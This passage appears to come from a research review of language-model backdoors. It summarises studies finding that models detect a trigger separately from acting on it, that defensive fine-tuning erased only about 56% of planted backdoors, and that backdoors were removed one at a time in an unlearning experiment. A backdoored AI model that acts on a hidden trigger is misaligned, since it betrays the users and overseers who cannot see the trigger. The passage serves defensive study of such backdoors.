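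Two other studies support the distinction between recognising a trigger and acting on it. *LLM Forensics* found separate internal features for detecting the trigger, passing the signal on and tracking the output language. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) also concludes, from agents' behaviour, that an agent can recognise a trigger without acting on it. Its defensive fine-tuning, designed to displace an unknown backdoor, erased only about 56% of the original backdoors in 115 experiments.

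*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) comes closest to the missing measurement. The researchers trained models with eight backdoors, removed one at a time, and tracked the success rates of the others and the models' activations on the trigger words. But they removed each backdoor deliberately, whereas a user who fine-tunes on clean data doesn't know there is anything to remove.
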